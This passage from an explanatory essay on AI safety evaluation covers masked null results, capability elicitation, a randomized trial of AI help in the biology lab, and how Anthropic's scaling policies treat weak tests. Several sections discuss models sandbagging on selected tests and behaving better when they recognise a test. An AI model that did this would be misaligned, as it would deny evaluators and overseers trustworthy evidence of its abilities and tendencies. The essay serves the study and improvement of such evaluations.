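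Kaur describes how a model could itself hide the effect being tested for. If the model infers that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole test, every result depends on that strategy. Any number of results together can then provide no more evidence about the model's safety than the strategy does.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by spreading their trials over several prompts, harnesses and teams, so that one fault cannot invalidate them all. Improving the method before adding trials also helps. Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical red-team campaign, in which experts try by any means to make a model misbehave. If the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, its failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. It would take about 4,400 fixed requests to learn as much about a harm that occurs 0.1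 percent of the time in dangerous models and half as often in acceptable ones. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5.

A high success rate against dangerous models is therefore not enough. But to measure either rate, evaluators need models they already know to be dangerous or acceptable. Models with deliberately hidden abilities only approximate these.

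### Whether a test can ever set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations establish only lower bounds on ability. Breaking into a network shows that a model can do so, but when a model fails, evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they got the best out of it. More training, better tools or a new way of using the model might produce a success, as happened when Project Zero re-tested GPT-4 Turbo. A model that is poor at every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from material in the prompt. Evaluators may not have thought to test the ability that turns out to matter.

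This is convincing as a claim about everything a model could ever be made to do. But a company usually needs to know only what its own users could do with this version while the company is offering it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle answer that question, provided evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities and attackers cannot steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. They think current evaluations very probably fall short.

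Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what a company would have to show. For risks from users, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model, and its results bound the risk if the team is more capable than those people. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might use the model. Comparing labour and skill is fairly straightforward.

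The comparison is valid only for a fixed model in fixed conditions. As outsiders invent better tools and training methods, the company has to repeat the test using them. It can respond to a bad result only if the model is still on its own servers, because it can't withdraw published weights. Also, no red team is as capable as everyone who might work on the model once the weights are public.

A wide margin of safety also helps. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that tests of dangerous abilities give a cautious answer when the developer can show one. If the model in the network test could not get into a network with no password, a somewhat better prompt would probably not make it a skilled hacker. But *Safety Cases* warns that later improvements in tools are hard to rule out, and it predicts that inability arguments will work less well as models become more capable.

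So Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is too strong for a model that stays on the company's servers, if the company keeps testing it with a team stronger than the likely attackers. It seems right for a model with published weights, and it may be right for a model that acts on its own, because such a model could use abilities that no human had brought out.

Redwood Research treats that last risk separately. A developer can start with a version trained to follow every request, including harmful ones, and list the reasons it might still underperform. A general reluctance to do harm would show up in many tasks, so training on a few dangerous tasks should remove it. Sandbagging on only one or two important tests would be much harder to remove, because it might never appear during training.

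The developer can instead train the model on the dangerous task itself, as the auditing game suggested. Redwood Research says this works only if the model would also sandbag on the training tasks, training penalizes it for doing so, and the penalty changes its behaviour. Each condition can fail. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with another AI, and that task is among the other five, training will not remove the sandbagging. Training on human demonstrations can also lower the performance of a model that does better with its own methods. On RE-Bench, a set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.

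A developer can also look for signs that a model is sandbagging, such as solving hard problems but failing easy ones, or scoring below the trend set by earlier models. These signs are weak for unfamiliar skills, because nobody knows how well the model should do. Redwood Research doubted that models at the time could sandbag on selected tests, but Kaur now treats deliberate underperformance on tests the model recognises as a real possibility.

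### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

In most of the tests described so far, a model worked alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what beginners could do with a model's help. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

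Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The researchers had planned for rates of about 40 and 19 percent. They describe the trial as underpowered and calculate that it had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

On these figures, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that AI does not help. A trial like this comes out non-significant at least 95 percent of the time if AI does not help and 64 percent of the time if it doubles the odds, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. For a tripling, the ratio is about 3.5. The actual counts are slightly more informative because the AI group did a little worse. With the best-fitting baseline rate for each hypothesis, they favour no effect over a doubling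 by a factor of roughly 2.4 and over a tripling by about 6.

The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning such studies around the smallest increase that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. That would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 33 percent, which this trial would almost certainly have detected. They also recommend an equivalence test when a difference is not significant. With so few completions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial would therefore pass the test if the company set the threshold for concern at a fivefold increase, but fail if it set the threshold at a doubling.

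Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a statistically significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI makes success in a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small reduction in success and more than a doubling.

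The main problem was that the tasks were too hard for nearly everyone, so there were few completions to compare. This is not a masked result, because nobody has found a fault that stopped the trial from detecting a benefit of AI, and it did detect one in cell growing. A third group with a human tutor would have been a useful positive control. If that group had also failed, it would have suggested that eight weeks was too short for any help to show up in the completion rate.

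The participants' skill with AI is harder to classify. They had four hours of training in using the models, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences. Real beginners with that much training would have the same difficulties, so none of this weakens a claim about them. It is under-elicitation, though, if the claim is about what the models could do for a more practised user. Hong and colleagues accept that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped much. The researchers had also switched off the models' safety filters, so refusals are a less likely explanation for the null result.

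The age of the models affects only how far the result applies. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived on the 28th day. The trial is still just as good a measurement of those models, but it is weak evidence about their successors. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do. It supports the claim that beginners with a little training probably did not get a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but may well have got a modest one.

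### When the model recognises the test

Some evaluations measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. An evaluator might give a model 300 chances to hide a flaw in a customer's software, apparently unobserved, and find that it never does. But a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Suppose the model recognised 240 of the 300 situations as tests and would have behaved well in those however it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 60 trials are then informative, so the evaluator's upper limit on the rate of sabotage rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent. This assumes that the 60 are typical. If the model misses the signs of a test mainly in dull, low-stakes situations, its good behaviour there may not carry over to important ones. If it recognised all 300, the evaluation provides no evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

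An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding its skill at hacking can train it to hack and see how good it becomes. This usual remedy for under-elicitation does not work when she wants to measure the model's tendency to sabotage software. Training the model to sabotage would change that tendency, so the result would show only that the model can learn to do it.

She can instead try to suppress the recognition and measure again. She might make the situations more realistic, or dampen the model's internal activity that tracks whether it is being tested. This is like switching off the metal detector's iron filter, and it needs the same checks. If the model now sabotages 18 of the 300 pieces of software, she has to check that her interference did not cause the sabotage. She could disturb the model's internal activity to the same degree in an unrelated way and see whether it behaves just as badly.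 If the model still behaves well when she measures again, she needs evidence that she suppressed the recognition, since a model may recognise a test without saying so.

Barnett and Thiergart think that such staged temptations can reveal a dangerous tendency but can never provide robust evidence that a model is safe. If a model still behaves well when its recognition of the test is suppressed, that seems to be stronger evidence of safety than they allow, provided the evaluator has shown that her method exposes misbehaviour in a model trained to behave well only in tests. Without such a control, she can reasonably decline to draw a conclusion. She should make clear in her report that this is different from finding that the model failed, because a hurried reader may mistake "no conclusion" for either a pass or a fail.

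Companies now mention the problem in their policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company expects to keep meeting its standard for misaligned models but cannot guarantee it, partly because models may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also calls for outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead.

### How Anthropic has treated its own weak tests

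METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published minimum standards for elicitation (METR, 2024). It recommended at least basic training in following instructions and using tools, room for the model to reason, access to a command line and a way to manage long tasks. It described its advice as informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method.

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) reviews the policy's first year and acknowledges that some tests lacked standard techniques. The company said it might have got "slightly better model performance" in those tests by letting the model reason step by step or by taking the best of several answers. It judged the risk to be minimal because the models were still far enough below its danger thresholds.

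An employee who worked on stress-testing the company's safety measures was blunter in an online discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, writing that there had been "significant under-elicitation" but that the thresholds were so distant that better elicitation would probably not have reached them. This argument from a wide margin of safety is good if the company has an independent idea of how much better elicitation would add, but the tests that measured the margin were the same ones that had under-elicited the models. If a model scores 10 percent and the threshold is 50, it is safely below the threshold if better prompts usually add 10 points, but may not be if they sometimes add 60.

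Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published with that announcement, set a stricter standard. It required the company to show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. The company had to test versions of the model without safety training, since that training might hide an ability, and consider what an attacker could gain from tools, extra training and expert prompts. It also had to check that a poor result reflected the model and not the design of the test. If the company could not show all this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

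Under that rule, if a null result turned out to be masked, the company no longer had evidence that the model was below the threshold and had to apply the stronger safeguards, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

Under the same policy, a new model needed a full assessment only if it was notably more capable than the last model to have had one, or if six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. If a flaw in the earlier assessment had hidden that model's abilities, the company could have excused later models from full assessment by comparing them with a model it had misjudged.

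Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. The current version of its policy, from July, requires Risk Reports every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these go further than the system cards published with each model because they also assess the overall level of risk. Anthropic must include its evaluations and their results in each report, but the list of required contents sets no standard for elicitation. It must also review whether some earlier decisions to use models inside the company still seem reasonable in light of new information. This requirement is useful when someone finds that an evaluation hid an effect, but the 2024 rule gave a clearer instruction about what to do in the meantime.

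### Withdrawing, narrowing or keeping the claim

A company that learns of a fault should start from the exact claim it made, including the model version it tested, the users it had in mind and the success rate it ruled out. After checking that the fault was present in the original test, it can ask which parts of the claim the fault affects. The table applies this to the test with 300 practice networks.

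| What the company finds | What to do with the claim | What it can still say |
|---|---|---|
| The software cut off every plan after the first page | Withdraw it | Nobody has yet tested whether the model's full plans work |
| The model had no hacking tools | Narrow it | A beginner who asks for a plan and follows it will rarely get in |
| The technician mistyped 15 of the 300 plans | Keep it, with a corrected limit | At most about 1.05 percent of such plans work, up from 1 percent |

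Withdrawing the claim only returns the company to what it knew before the test, which may include worrying results from similar models. If the company cannot find out whether the fault was present, it should stop quoting the old limit.

A narrowed claim also needs care, because people tend to narrow a claim just enough to save the decision that depends on it. The company should describe the users the claim still covers by what they can do, then check that these are the users it has. It could check how many of its customers already connect the model to other software. If a fifth of them do, a claim about people who only ask for plans is of little use in judging the risk of offering the model to everyone.

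The company then has to find every decision it based on the old claim. In this example, it might have released the model to the public, relaxed its monitoring of conversations about hacking, and skipped a full test of the next model. For each decision, it should ask whether it would have done the same without the claim. It may decide to leave the model on sale because its monitoring would catch most attacks anyway, but conclude that it should not have skipped the next model's test.

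How quickly the company should act depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A re-test may take weeks, and an attacker could use the model in the meantime. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy listed some temporary measures for a company that cannot put full safeguards in place at once, such as blocking certain answers, switching to a less capable model for some subjects or making automatic monitoring more sensitive. These measures are fairly inexpensive, and the company can reverse them if the re-test shows that the model is poor at hacking.

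If the company has published the model's weights, it can do none of this. It can warn the firms most at risk and help them protect their networks, but anyone who has downloaded the model can keep it. A company considering publishing weights should therefore look for masks in its negative results first, and demand much stronger evidence than it would for a model it could withdraw.
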